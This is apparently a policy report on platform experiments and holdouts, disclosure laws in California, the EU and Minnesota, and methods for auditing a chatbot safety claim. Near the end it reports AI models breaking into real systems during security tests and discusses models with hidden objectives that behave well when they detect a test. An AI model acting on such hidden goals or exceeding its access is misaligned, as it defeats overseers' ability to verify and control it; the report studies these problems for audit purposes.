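The project had an official observer, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who was neither paid by Meta nor a member of the research team. Wagner attended more than 500 hours of meetings and interviewed 41 of the people involved. He judged the studies rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, but concluded that the project should not be a model for others because it had "independence by permission" from Meta.

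In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner said that the academics never had the raw data on individual users. He also said that some wanted to invent and test new features that might reduce polarisation, but Meta would not allow it. That refusal is hard to reconcile with Facebook's promise not to restrict their questions.

Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one episode that fits this description, the academics working on a paper asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, one of the academics said it was a pity they had not had such data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used it. Meta had been supplying a different kind of network data for another of the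 project's papers. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers advised starting with the experiments on people's feeds, which they expected to show the smallest effects. These experiments were also the quickest to analyse, and the academics agreed to the order. But the early headlines suggested Facebook was not to blame for polarisation, when more than a dozen papers were still unpublished.

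Wagner saw no sign that Meta's researchers held back on methods, and said the academics learned a lot about the company that they could not have learned otherwise. The arrangement was weakest where the academics did not know what to ask. They could check every line of an analysis's code and still miss a change to the feed that did not appear in the code.

### Ad tests that send each version to different people

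Advertisers also depend on a platform's comparisons. Facebook and Google let them test two ads against each other, and a charity might use such a test to choose an ad for a teenage helpline. Braun and Schwartz (2025), in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong*, warn that "divergent delivery" can make the people who see one ad differ from those who see the other. Even if the platform splits the audience at random, its software then shows each ad to the people in that half who seem most likely to respond to it.

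Suppose ad B is 10% better than ad A with every kind of person, but the software shows ad A mostly to people who click on many ads:

| | Click rate among frequent clickers | Click rate among others | Share of viewers who are frequent clickers | Click rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 4.0% | 1.0% | 70% | 3.1% |
| Ad B | 4.4% | 1.1% | 30% | 2.1% |

The test makes ad A look nearly 50% better, so the charity picks the worse ad. More viewers would not help, because the software would keep sending the ads to different kinds of people.

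The groups in an ad test differ even though the ads stay the same, whereas in the election study the groups were alike but the control group's feed changed. The charity could avoid the problem by comparing everyone assigned to each ad, including those who never saw it, if the platform provided the figures. That would fairly measure the combined effect of each ad and the platform's targeting, but not the effect of the ad alone. Braun and Schwartz note that platforms have little incentive to help advertisers separate the ad's effect from the targeting's.

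### A log of every other change

Researchers who rely on a platform's comparison need the assignment log, a record of who actually received each version, and a log of every other change that could have affected either group during the experiment. For each change, this last log should give the start and end dates, what the change did, which users it reached and whether it affected one group more than the other.

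The log has to include mistakes as well as planned changes. According to González-Bailón and colleagues' timeline, Facebook's system for removing or restricting prominent posts that broke its rules failed in early November 2020. Engineers did not realise until mid-January, by which time it had let through 3,100 highly viral posts. In December, Facebook also mistakenly switched off three of the emergency measures too early and decided not to restore them.

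With such a log, Guess and colleagues could have compared the two feeds separately for the weeks before, during and after the main emergency measures. If the algorithm's advantage had suddenly grown in early November and shrunk in December, the measures would be the likely cause. Academics with approved projects can apply for anonymised data from the studies, so outsiders may still be able to try this if the data record what people saw each week. The survey results are harder to divide this way because each person answered only a few surveys.

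Meta could also have added a third group that kept the ordinary algorithm throughout. Comparing it with the regular control group would have measured the effect of the emergency measures directly. But Meta would have had to withhold a safety feature from thousands of people during a tense election. This raises the same objections as TikTok's holdout, although these participants had at least agreed to be in a study.

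A log would not have put anyone at extra risk, and Meta evidently had most of the information, since it gave the congressional committee a full, dated list of the measures. Academics with no legal right to such a log can make it a condition of taking part, while the company still needs their agreement.

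## What does the law let regulators, auditors and researchers see?

The academics who studied Facebook's 2020 election feeds had no legal right to a log of what Meta changed. Newer laws in California, the European Union and Minnesota give auditors, researchers or the public a right to some of what companies know about their products. TikTok's filter-bubble holdout is a good test of whether outsiders could have used these laws to learn that the experiment existed, who was in the control group, and what TikTok found.

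### California's Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a chatbot can qualify even if nobody designed it for companionship, so the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. Most of the duties start on 1 July 2027 and apply only to companies that let children use their chatbots.

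The law first requires a company to carry out its own risk assessment before it makes a new or substantially modified chatbot available in California. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each harm the law covers, such as severe psychological harm to a child, and describe the company's methods at a high level. The company must then take reasonable measures against the risks it has found, and document them.

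This assessment probably comes too early to include an A/B test of the new version. If a company gives a new model to 1% of its Californian users, it has arguably made the model available in the state, so the assessment should already be finished. The next assessment could include the test's result, but the law doesn't require the company to run a test. The June draft would have required companies to consider data from actual use, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The enacted text has no such requirement.

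An outside auditor must complete the first audit by 1 January 2029, or before release if the chatbot comes out after that date, and further audits must follow every two years. A company also needs an audit before it releases a modified version that its own risk assessment shows to be riskier for children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

Whether that early audit happens depends heavily on the company's own judgment. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI's automated test and its experiments with real users gave conflicting results on self-harm. A company with similarly mixed results, perhaps from a test outside California, could decide that the risk had not risen and release the model without an early audit.

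Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, and a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, determines which one applies. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, as Ramos reports, and became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). If it takes effect by 1 January 2027, as California laws usually do, the shorter version applies. Both versions require the auditor to be an independent third party. The longer version also bars financial ties between auditor and company, requires the report to explain the audit's methods, and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The shorter version omits these rules, presumably because AB 1405 has its own rules for auditors.

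The auditor mainly reports whether the company has adopted and followed the policies the law requires. But the report must also describe the company's protective measures and include "documentation of the testing that was performed to evaluate the efficacy" of those measures. If a company used an A/B test to find out whether its alerts to parents worked, the test should therefore appear in the report.

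This clause does not require a control group, a minimum sample or any particular outcome. If the company had run only offline evaluations, the auditor would document them but would not have to repeat them or judge whether they were convincing. A holdout like TikTok's could also fall outside the clause. TikTok's reviewers explained the holdout's size by the need to measure daily active users, and a company could argue that such an experiment doesn't evaluate whether a protection works.

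The auditor can see all the documentation the audit reasonably requires, but the company can insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no notes or copies. Few other people see much:

| Document | Who sees it | Would it reveal an experiment on a safety feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company and its auditor | Only if the company counts the experiment as an evaluation of a covered harm |
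| Full audit report | The company, and the state's Attorney General if there is cause to request it | Yes, if the experiment tested whether a protection worked, though the company can redact trade secrets |
| Summary for the Attorney General | The Attorney General, within 30 business days | Probably in outline, since it must cover the auditor's findings on protective measures |
| High-level summary | The public, within 90 days | Not necessarily |
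| Child safety policy | The public | No |

The Attorney General can use the full report to enforce the law, but the report is otherwise confidential. Earlier drafts allowed more disclosure. One would have required the Attorney General to publish an annual report on the audits from 2028, according to the official digests collected by CalMatters (2026). The June draft would also have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. A coalition of trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed that draft unless legislators made it less prescriptive and burdensome.

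The law may do more to prevent a chatbot company from running a holdout like TikTok's than to reveal one. It requires certain protections for every child using a covered chatbot, including a crisis protocol and time limits that only a parent can change. A company that withheld one of these protections from 10,000 children to measure its effect would apparently break the law. It could owe up to $150 million, since the penalty for an intentional violation is up to $15,000 per child. The company could still compare a stricter and a milder version of a protection if both met the legal minimum.

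Adam's Law requires only one test with real people. By January 2028, and every two years after that, companies must check that representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. This could produce much better evidence than the study of 11 teenagers trying to find settings on social media, but the companies don't have to publish it.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

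The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties have applied to TikTok, Facebook and Instagram since 2023. The platforms' owners must assess the risks their services pose to society, including risks to minors and mental well-being, and take effective measures against those risks. Under Article 37, they must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

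Auditors have much broader powers in the EU than in California. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires a company to supply any information the audit needs, including personal data, and to give access to its algorithms and test environments. The company's staff must answer questions, and the company may not influence the auditor's choice of methods. The regulation's definition of a "test", reproduced by Eurlexa, includes experiments, so an auditor could ask for the results of every holdout that affected European teenagers.

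But the auditor does not have to use these powers. The auditor judges whether the company met its legal obligations, using criteria based on the company's own benchmarks. If the company meets a benchmark that the auditor would like to see improved, the verdict is "positive with comments". Suppose a company's benchmark were to give a new protection to 90% of users within a year. The company would meet it even if it withheld the protection from the other 10% as a holdout. A strict auditor could still ask for evidence that the protection was effective, since the DSA requires effective measures, and the holdout would be the best evidence available.

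Companies must publish the audit report within three months of the audit's completion, according to EUR-Lex. They can remove confidential information from the public version, but regulators get the full report. An experiment could therefore be in the auditor's files without the public learning of it.

### Researchers' access to A/B tests

Academics have a more direct route under Article 40 of the DSA, which lets vetted researchers request internal data to study risks to society in the EU and assess whether companies' measures against those risks work. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025).

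Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they can keep the data secure. If the regulator in the company's EU base (Ireland for TikTok, Meta and OpenAI) approves, it sends the company a formal request and posts an overview online. The company can ask for changes, for example because it does not have the data. Commercial objections may lead to tighter security, such as making researchers work inside a protected computer system, but they do not automatically justify refusal.

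The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data that researchers can request, among them data on the testing of new features before deployment, "including the results of A/B tests", and data on content moderation systems, including changelogs. Companies should also supply the changelogs and other documentation needed to understand the data they hand over. The academics on the 2020 election project needed such records of Facebook's emergency measures.

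These examples are in the regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law but don't themselves create duties. They also refer to tests run before deployment, while a holdout runs after it. That shouldn't rule out a request for a holdout's results, because the list only gives examples and the right covers research into whether protective measures work. For TikTok's filter-bubble holdout, researchers would also have to explain what the results showed about risks in the EU, because the people in it were in the United States.

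Researchers would also have to know about the experiment, or at least suspect it exists. Companies should publish catalogues of their data, including data on their protective measures, but the catalogues need not be exhaustive. As in the election project, a company might not disclose information that nobody requests. A vetted researcher might get around this by first requesting a list of every experiment on a particular protection, with dates and group sizes, and then choosing which results to request.

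People who don't qualify as vetted researchers, such as staff at a nonprofit, can access data that is already public on the service. They can use it to study what a platform shows people, but not to tell who is in a control group.

Some academics want vetted researchers to be able to run their own experiments on platforms. Article 40 gives them a right to data but doesn't let them change the product, so they can study a control group only if one already exists. The proposal would overcome one of the election project's main limits, since Meta had refused to let academics test new features of their own. It would also let researchers measure outcomes that a company prefers not to. But someone would have to decide who was responsible if an experiment harmed people, and participants would need the same protections as in any other research.

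### Is ChatGPT covered in Europe?

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to the very large search engines that the DSA regulates most strictly, as it announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The extra duties this brings had not begun by early December, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. If the first audit takes a year from then, its report may not be public until spring 2028.

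It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties will cover. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the 159.1 million people who use its search function are only a fraction of its EU users, and that a chat need not involve a web search. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that most conversations may fall outside the rules. The DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT who is standing in a local election, but it may not apply if they then discuss with ChatGPT whom to vote for.

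OpenAI's claims about replies to people in distress mostly concern such conversations. A researcher who asked for the A/B tests behind those claims might be told that the tests have nothing to do with search. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest countering that companies must also assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function. The same model produces ChatGPT's chat replies and its search answers, so an experiment on a new model could be relevant to both. The Commission and the courts have not yet settled the question.

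The Commission could instead have called ChatGPT a platform, a category that includes social media. But Stan points out that platforms are usually not liable for what their users post, and that applying this rule to a chatbot would have implied that its replies were someone else's content.

### Minnesota's rule on publishing experiments

On paper, Minnesota's law goes further than California's or the EU's because it requires companies to publish their experiments without being asked. The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (2024) took effect on 1 July 2025. Its section *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) requires social media platforms to post a description of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. The description must include the experimental conditions, so it should reveal any control group.

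The platform must also post each condition's results, but only for how people viewed or engaged with certain kinds of content:

- content that users say is of high or low quality;
- content that fits or conflicts with the preferences users have expressed;
- content that breaks the platform's rules.

If TikTok ran a holdout like the filter-bubble one today, it would have to disclose the holdout's existence and its effect on people's exposure to rule-breaking videos. It might not have to disclose the effect on exposure to sad videos that broke no rules, which made up most of Chase Nasca's feed. TikTok could also keep the effect on daily active users secret. It could do the same with the main result of its 60-minute prompt test, since the time teenagers spend in the app is not on the list.

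Companies would find it hard to avoid the 1,000-user threshold by running smaller tests. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, a test on 999 people in two equal groups could reliably detect a drop in exposure to abuse from 4% only if the rate fell to about 0.5% or lower. To measure a smaller effect, a company would have to include more people, which would require it to publish the test.

For the same reason, the duty covers an enormous number of experiments, most of them on minor details such as the colour of a button. The few tests that matter for safety could be hard to find in a full list, and the law doesn't require companies to identify them. It also doesn't require companies to report sample sizes or margins of error, without which readers can't tell a small effect from chance.

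Project DISCO's *Minnesota Bills Miss the Mark and Could Leave Users in Dark*, a technology trade group's response to the bills, called the transparency requirements overbearing and warned of possible constitutional problems. It is unclear how far platforms have complied since the law took effect. The legislature's 2026 amendment, *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, keeps the experiment clause and, starting in July 2027, requires platforms to explain how they estimate users' ages. The law applies to social media, so it probably doesn't cover experiments on ChatGPT.

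### A proposal to regulate through experiment results

A year before Minnesota passed its law, Lubin and Iyer (2023) proposed a more selective system in *How Tech Regulation Can Leverage Product Experimentation Results*, published on the legal site Lawfare. Lubin had directed digital strategy at the White House under President Obama, and Iyer had spent more than four years at Meta. They argue that regulators should see the same evidence that companies use to make product decisions.

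Under their proposal, a large platform would record what each product experiment changed and which metrics moved or stayed the same. The law could require the platform to measure outcomes that matter to society, such as bullying. The platform would also have to document how the results related to its decisions and to the responsible team's goals. Regulators or approved researchers would have regular access, and the results would become public later.

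The link to decisions is especially useful. If a company dropped a filter after a test showed that it cut abuse by 25% but also cut daily use by 1%, the record would contain both the result and the decision. Blackburn and Blumenthal sought almost exactly this information when they asked TikTok whether it had ever abandoned a safety feature because of engagement.

Lubin and Iyer illustrate the value of such records with leaked Facebook documents. In 2021, the company tested three changes meant to reduce the influence of reshared posts, as part of an effort to limit inflammatory content in countries at risk of violence. Another document showed that one of these changes had reduced misinformation about health and civic matters by 7% to 12%. The overall results of the 2021 test are not public, so outsiders know that Facebook compared the three changes but not which worked best.

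Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some test results from competitors, who could use them to learn a company's plans. Lubin and Iyer would limit disclosure to metrics of public interest, show recent results only to regulators and approved researchers, and delay publication until the results were of little use to competitors. This interest seems fairly weak for a safety feature, because a company could publish, for example, that 4.0% of the control group and 3.0% of the treated group saw abuse without revealing how its filter works.

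Privacy is even less of an obstacle, because experiment results are usually averages over thousands of people. An auditor checking those averages would need individual records, but could examine them on a secure system without the records leaving the company. Small groups need more care, because a published result for 12 teenagers in one town who had sought help for self-harm might identify one of them.

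The most serious objection is that companies might stop testing, as Thorburn and colleagues warned. A company is unlikely to give up A/B tests altogether, because it needs them to learn which ideas make money, but it could more easily stop measuring harm. A platform that recorded only time spent and advertising revenue could disclose every experiment it ran and reveal nothing about safety. Requiring certain safety metrics, as Lubin and Iyer suggest, would largely prevent this, though a company could still choose a flattering definition of "bullying" or release a feature to everyone without a test.

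Congress has considered narrower measures. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill, would give researchers access to platform data through the National Science Foundation. Lubin and Iyer observed in 2023 that none of the proposals then before Congress focused on A/B tests. The version of the Kids Online Safety Act that senators reintroduced in 2025 would require large platforms to publish annual reports on risks to minors, based on independent audits. Such an audit might mention an experiment, but neither bill focuses on publishing experiment results.

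### What lawsuits reveal

Lawsuits have so far exposed more about withheld safety features than disclosure laws have. TikTok's internal review of Chase Nasca's account became public through litigation, as did the allegations about Algo Refresh and the 92-second result. This is partly because the European and Minnesotan rules on experiments date only from 2025, and California's first audits may not arrive until 2029.

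Lawsuits also have the advantage of discovery, which in an American civil case lets each side demand relevant documents from the other, send it written questions and question its employees under oath. State attorneys general can often demand documents before they sue. Lawyers can ask for all documents about protections that a company withheld from minors without knowing that a particular holdout exists. The company then has to search for those documents, and if it hides something, a judge can penalize it.

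Lawyers could in principle obtain the assignment log and have their own statistician analyse it, but a judge may decide that the request is too broad or too expensive for the case. Companies can also withhold confidential communications with their lawyers. Many cases end early, often because of Section 230.

Most of what a company hands over stays secret. Judges commonly issue protective orders, which let the other side use confidential documents in the case but not publish them. If a lawyer wants to quote one in a court filing, the passage may be blacked out or the filing sealed until a judge has weighed the company's reasons for secrecy against the public's interest in open courts. A judge in New York unsealed the Algo Refresh allegations, while one in Kentucky sealed the whole complaint against TikTok. If a case settles, documents not filed in court may never become public.

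Lawsuits are also slow to reveal experiments and their results. The public learned about TikTok's filter-bubble holdout more than four years after the company placed Chase Nasca's account in it. The 92-second result came out about a year and a half after TikTok announced its 60-minute prompt, when millions of parents had already had the chance to rely on the prompt.

The documents that become public are also a skewed sample. Lawyers suing TikTok benefit from quoting a test in which a protection barely worked, but not from mentioning five in which other protections worked well. Even an accurate quotation can leave out what readers need to judge it, as with the 92-second result. A trial can fill some of these gaps, because the company can present its own documents and both sides can question each other's experts.

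TikTok could support its complaint about selective quotation by publishing the full results of the 60-minute experiment, including the size of each group, the dates and the margin of error.

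## How could an independent auditor verify a claimed effect?

Suppose a company gives a new chatbot feature to 90% of its American teenage users in March and withholds it from the other 10%, the holdout group. It then announces that the feature has "cut harmful replies to teenagers by 40%". An independent auditor, a body outside the company that reaches its own verdict, must decide whether the claim is true.

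No generally accepted criteria exist for auditing the most advanced AI systems, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Their general recommendations, combined with standard checks on experiments, suggest seven steps:

| Step | Access the auditor needs | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the claim, outcome and population | The company's definitions and original test plan | An outcome that the company chose after seeing the results |
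| Obtain the assignment log and a log of concurrent changes | The feature-flag system and release records | Another change that affected one of the groups |
| Check the randomisation | A row of data for every teenager, including use before the test | Lost or misassigned users |
| Have outside raters judge conversations | A random sample from both groups | A lenient definition of harm, or a biased judge |
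| Rerun the analysis | The raw data and the company's code | Coding mistakes, and missing weeks or users |
| Compare the log with test accounts | Accounts that the company can't recognise | A log that doesn't match the product |
| State how long the finding holds | Notice of later changes | A true result that the company cites for a different product |

### Fixing the claim

The announcement is too vague to test, so the auditor could restate it as a specific claim, such as "From 2 to 29 March, American teenagers with the feature had 40% fewer conversations containing a harmful reply, per person, than teenagers in the holdout." The auditor would also need a written definition of "harmful", with examples.

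Counting harm per person, as this version does, matters because the rate per conversation can fall even when harm doesn't. Suppose the holdout has 10 harmful conversations per 1,000, and the updated app also splits long chats into shorter ones, so that what used to count as three conversations now counts as five. The rate per conversation falls from 10 per 1,000 to 6, a 40% cut, although teenagers receive as many harmful replies as before.

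The auditor also needs a list of the teenagers as it stood on 1 March. A teenager who dislikes the feature might register again as an adult and disappear from the company's figures, and those who encounter the feature most often may have the most reason to do so.

Brundage and colleagues recommend writing down the question, the metrics and the criteria for success before anyone knows the results. It is too late to do this properly for a claim the company has already announced, but the auditor can still set the criteria before seeing any data. The auditor can also test the claim on weeks the company has not analysed, if the holdout is still running. If the holdout has ended, a new test would mean withholding the feature from teenagers again.

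This company did give a number. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and worries that people are discussing audits before there is something to audit. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which is much harder to measure than harmful replies.

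### The logs and the randomisation check

Besides the assignment log, the auditor needs a log of every other change made during the test. Facebook's 2020 election study lacked such a log. Brundage and colleagues list changes that can make a chatbot behave differently even when the model stays the same, such as a looser filter or new rules about which model answers some users. If the company also moved the feature group to a newer model on 10 March, that model may account for part of the 40%.

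The auditor should ask how the company compiled these records, because even an honest search can miss some. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company discovered the gap in August because it was assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

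Next, the auditor counts the teenagers in each group. Suppose the log lists a million of them, 898,000 with the feature and 102,000 in the holdout. A 90/10 split should have given 900,000 and 100,000. The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts are from what the company intended:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

χ² = 2,000² / 900,000 + 2,000² / 100,000 = 4.4 + 40 = 44.4

With two groups, chance alone gives a value above 3.84 in 5% of experiments and a value above 44 in fewer than one in 30 billion. Chance typically shifts the size of this holdout by about 300 people, but here it is off by 2,000. The company must have lost or misassigned some users.

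The feature may have failed to load on 2,000 old phones, and the software may have recorded their owners as part of the holdout, which would do little damage to the result. A more worrying possibility is that the holdout is complete and users are missing from the other group. If so, the 102,000 teenagers in the holdout are 10% of the original total, so the experiment began with 1,020,000, and 20,000 of the 918,000 who got the feature are missing from the log.

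Those 20,000 could in principle account for the whole effect. Suppose teenagers in the holdout average 0.1 harmful conversations a week. If the feature did nothing, the 918,000 would have about 91,800 a week in total. The remaining 898,000 have about 53,900, a rate 40% below the holdout's. The missing teenagers would then have had the other 37,900, or about two a week each. This is an extreme case, but it shows why an auditor can't ignore a loss of 2%.

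Correct totals would not prove that the assignment was random, because someone could have swapped equal numbers of teenagers between the groups. To rule that out, the auditor can recompute the hash for each user ID and check that it gives the group recorded in the log. The auditor should also compare the groups' conversations in February, before the feature existed. If the holdout was already getting more harmful replies then, the auditor can't attribute all of the March gap to the feature.

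### Judging conversations blind

The company probably counts harmful replies with software it built. To check the count, the auditor picks random conversations from both groups and gives them to outside raters, such as child psychologists, without telling them which version produced each one.

By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting a drop from 10 harmful conversations per 1,000 to 6 takes about 9,900 conversations per group. Reading them all once, at three minutes each, takes about 1,000 hours. If the raters found 99 harmful conversations in the holdout's sample and 59 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 17% to 56%. This assumes that both groups had the same number of conversations per teenager, which the auditor can check in the logs. The auditor could then report that the feature works, but could not confirm that it works as well as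 the company claims. To estimate the reduction to within five percentage points, the raters would need about 150,000 conversations per group.

An auditor can use the company's classifier to reduce the number of conversations that raters need to read. Raters would read many of the conversations it flagged, plus a small random sample of the rest to find harmful replies it missed. Suppose the holdout had 4 million conversations, of which the classifier flagged 100,000. If raters read 5,000 of the other 3.9 million, each harmful reply they found would represent about 780 that the company had not counted.

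Raters may be able to guess which version of the chatbot wrote a reply. If the feature adds a helpline banner, the auditor can remove the banner and have raters judge only the chatbot's text, but then the audit won't measure any benefit from the banner. To check whether the blinding worked, the auditor can ask raters afterwards to guess which version wrote each reply. The blinding failed if they are right far more than half the time.

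Rating errors also shrink the measured effect. If raters wrongly mark 5 in every 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, the two measured rates become about 15 and 11 per 1,000, and a true reduction of 40% is measured as 27%. A second rater should therefore read every conversation the first marks as harmful.

### The analysis, the test accounts and the expiry date

The auditor reruns the company's analysis from the raw data, using independently written code. The analysis should count every teenager in the group the company assigned them to, even if the feature never loaded for them. The auditor also needs the results for every week and outcome the company examined. If harmful conversations fell by 40% in the first week but by 28%, 25% and 27% in the next three, a claim of 40% would be true of the first week but higher than the four-week average of 30%.

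All the evidence so far has come from the company's own records, but an auditor can check the log from outside with test accounts. The auditor creates the accounts before the experiment starts, uses each one to send messages that should trigger the feature, and checks the responses before looking up the account in the log. An account that the log places in the holdout should not be getting the feature. If the log is wrong about 2% of users, there is a 95% chance that it is wrong about at least one of 150 test accounts. Looking up an account reveals it to the company, so the next audit needs new ones.

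An audit finding may be out of date within two months. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and to expire when these change materially. The auditor might write that the finding expires after a year, or sooner if the company replaces the model, changes what triggers the feature or releases it in another language. OpenAI updated or replaced ChatGPT's default model in August, October and November 2025, so an annual audit of such a product would usually describe a version that is no longer in use. Continuous monitoring could help, but experts have not agreed on how large a change should count.

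### Protecting the teenagers' privacy

The conversations most important to the audit are those teenagers would least want a stranger to read. Several methods can limit what the auditor sees, but they reduce the certainty of the findings by different amounts.

In a secure room, the auditor reads full conversations on the company's premises or on a monitored device and takes nothing away. Companies already use similar rooms to show their books to possible buyers. The auditor loses little certainty this way, but everyone else has to trust the auditor because they can't recheck the evidence. The company might also watch which records the auditor opens, which Brundage and colleagues argue a secure environment should prevent. Special hardware could in future let both sides keep their secrets, but the trials Brundage and colleagues describe, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, used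 only small systems not in public use.

Redacting names, schools and other identifying details lets more raters take part, but they may miss context, such as a mention that the user is 13. The problem is worse if the company withholds whole conversations as too sensitive. Suppose raters find 10 harmful conversations per 1,000 in the holdout and 6 in the feature group, but the company has withheld another 5 per 1,000 from each. If all the withheld conversations in the holdout were harmful and none in the feature group were, the feature group would have 60% fewer harmful conversations. In the reverse case, it would have 10% more. The auditor could avoid most of this uncertainty by doing the redaction itself, or by reading a random sample of the withheld material in a secure room.

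An auditor using aggregate queries gets only totals from the company's database. The system can refuse queries about very small groups or add a little random noise to each answer. Noise of about 10 barely changes a count of 40,000 but makes a count of 15 unreliable, so the auditor could check the overall result but not the result for a small group, such as 13-year-olds who had mentioned self-harm. Totals also can't show whether the replies the company counted as harmless really were. For a claim about harmful replies, aggregate queries can support the other methods but not replace them.

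### How a company could mislead the auditor

A company can choose a metric that makes a problem look small. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Facebook, which reported that only 0.08% of content views were of posts that broke its rules on bullying and harassment. In surveys, 11% of 13- to 15-year-olds said they had been bullied in the past week. Both figures can be true, because a teenager who sees 2,000 posts a week would come across one or two rule-breaking ones at Facebook's reported rate, and people can feel bullied by posts that break no rule. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own metrics instead of only checking the company's.

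The company could also treat test accounts differently. If it recognises the auditor's accounts, it can give them a safer model, and its log of which model they received will still be accurate. Accounts that have existed for months and behave like real teenagers' are harder to spot. Comparing their results with recordings from volunteer families would be better still. A chatbot company could also train its model on the auditor's test prompts. Brundage and colleagues suggest making companies promise not to do this, and planting distinctive text among the prompts that would later show whether they had.

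A company that improves its score without reducing harm is harder to catch. Regulators increasingly want such scores. In Britain, Ofcom has proposed that platforms collect safety metrics when they test recommendation systems. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, a formal analysis published in May, Burnat and Davidson (2026) asked which metrics would still be meaningful if a platform tried to game them.

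Say half of a platform's recommendations promote extreme dieting and the rest are harmless. The auditor's software scores a dieting video 0.9 out of 1 for harm with a blunt caption but 0.1 with a coy one. Harmless videos score 0. If the platform replaces every blunt caption with a coy one, its average score falls from 0.45 to 0.05, even though teenagers see the same videos.

Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group the versions that mean the same thing and give each one the highest score that any version in the group gets. Both captions now score 0.9, so swapping them achieves nothing. The new metric also puts a limit on the true harm:

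share of recommendations that are harmful ≤ average score / *α*

where *α* is the lowest score that a harmful item can receive. In one of their examples, a platform passes the audit if its average score is 0.20 or less. With the grouped metric, *α* is 0.85, so at most 23.5% of its recommendations can be harmful. With the ordinary metric, *α* is 0.10 and the limit is 200%, which says nothing at all.

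This works only if the auditor groups content correctly. If a warning about extreme dieting is in the same group as the videos that promote it, the warning will count as harmful too. Burnat and Davidson add an allowance for such mistakes, but they tested the method on invented data and left out several other ways to cheat, such as lobbying over the rules or using new kinds of disguise that the auditor had not listed. They studied recommendations, not chatbots. For a chatbot, the equivalent trick would be to give the same bad advice in gentler words, and an auditor would struggle to list all the ways to do that.

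### How sure does the auditor need to be?

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. These cover a company's safety practices as a whole, so checking one claim would probably cost less than their estimates, which they call very uncertain. But the levels are a useful guide to how much an auditor could say about the 40%:

| Level | Typical time and access | Could it verify the 40% claim? | Estimated cost |
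|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks, with the model's API and some internal documents | No, since the auditor largely takes the company's word | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with internal records, samples of logs and staff interviews | Yes, if the company is not set on deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years, with authority to examine anything | Yes, and it would expose most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
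| 4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Yes, even against determined deception | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for advanced AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered the third very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. Several work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and would gain from more auditing, though this work has also taught them what auditing involves.

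The seven steps correspond roughly to the second level. They would catch carelessness and most cherry-picking, but a company willing to forge its logs could probably get past them. If a company refuses without good reason to hand over a log, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

An audit can also be right about the feature and still give a false impression of the company. The 40% might hold for typed conversations while the voice version, which the auditor never examined, has no protection. The auditor's report should therefore list what the audit did not cover.

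### What no sample of replies can prove

An auditor can check a claim that harmful replies fell by 40% by examining replies, because the claim is about what happened. Some safety claims are about what a model would never do, and Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that evidence from replies cannot support them.

Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues but conceals. A model with such a goal that behaves well whenever it detects a test produces the same results as a model without one, so more tests won't distinguish them. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as whether a model can do something dangerous or treats one group of people worse than another.

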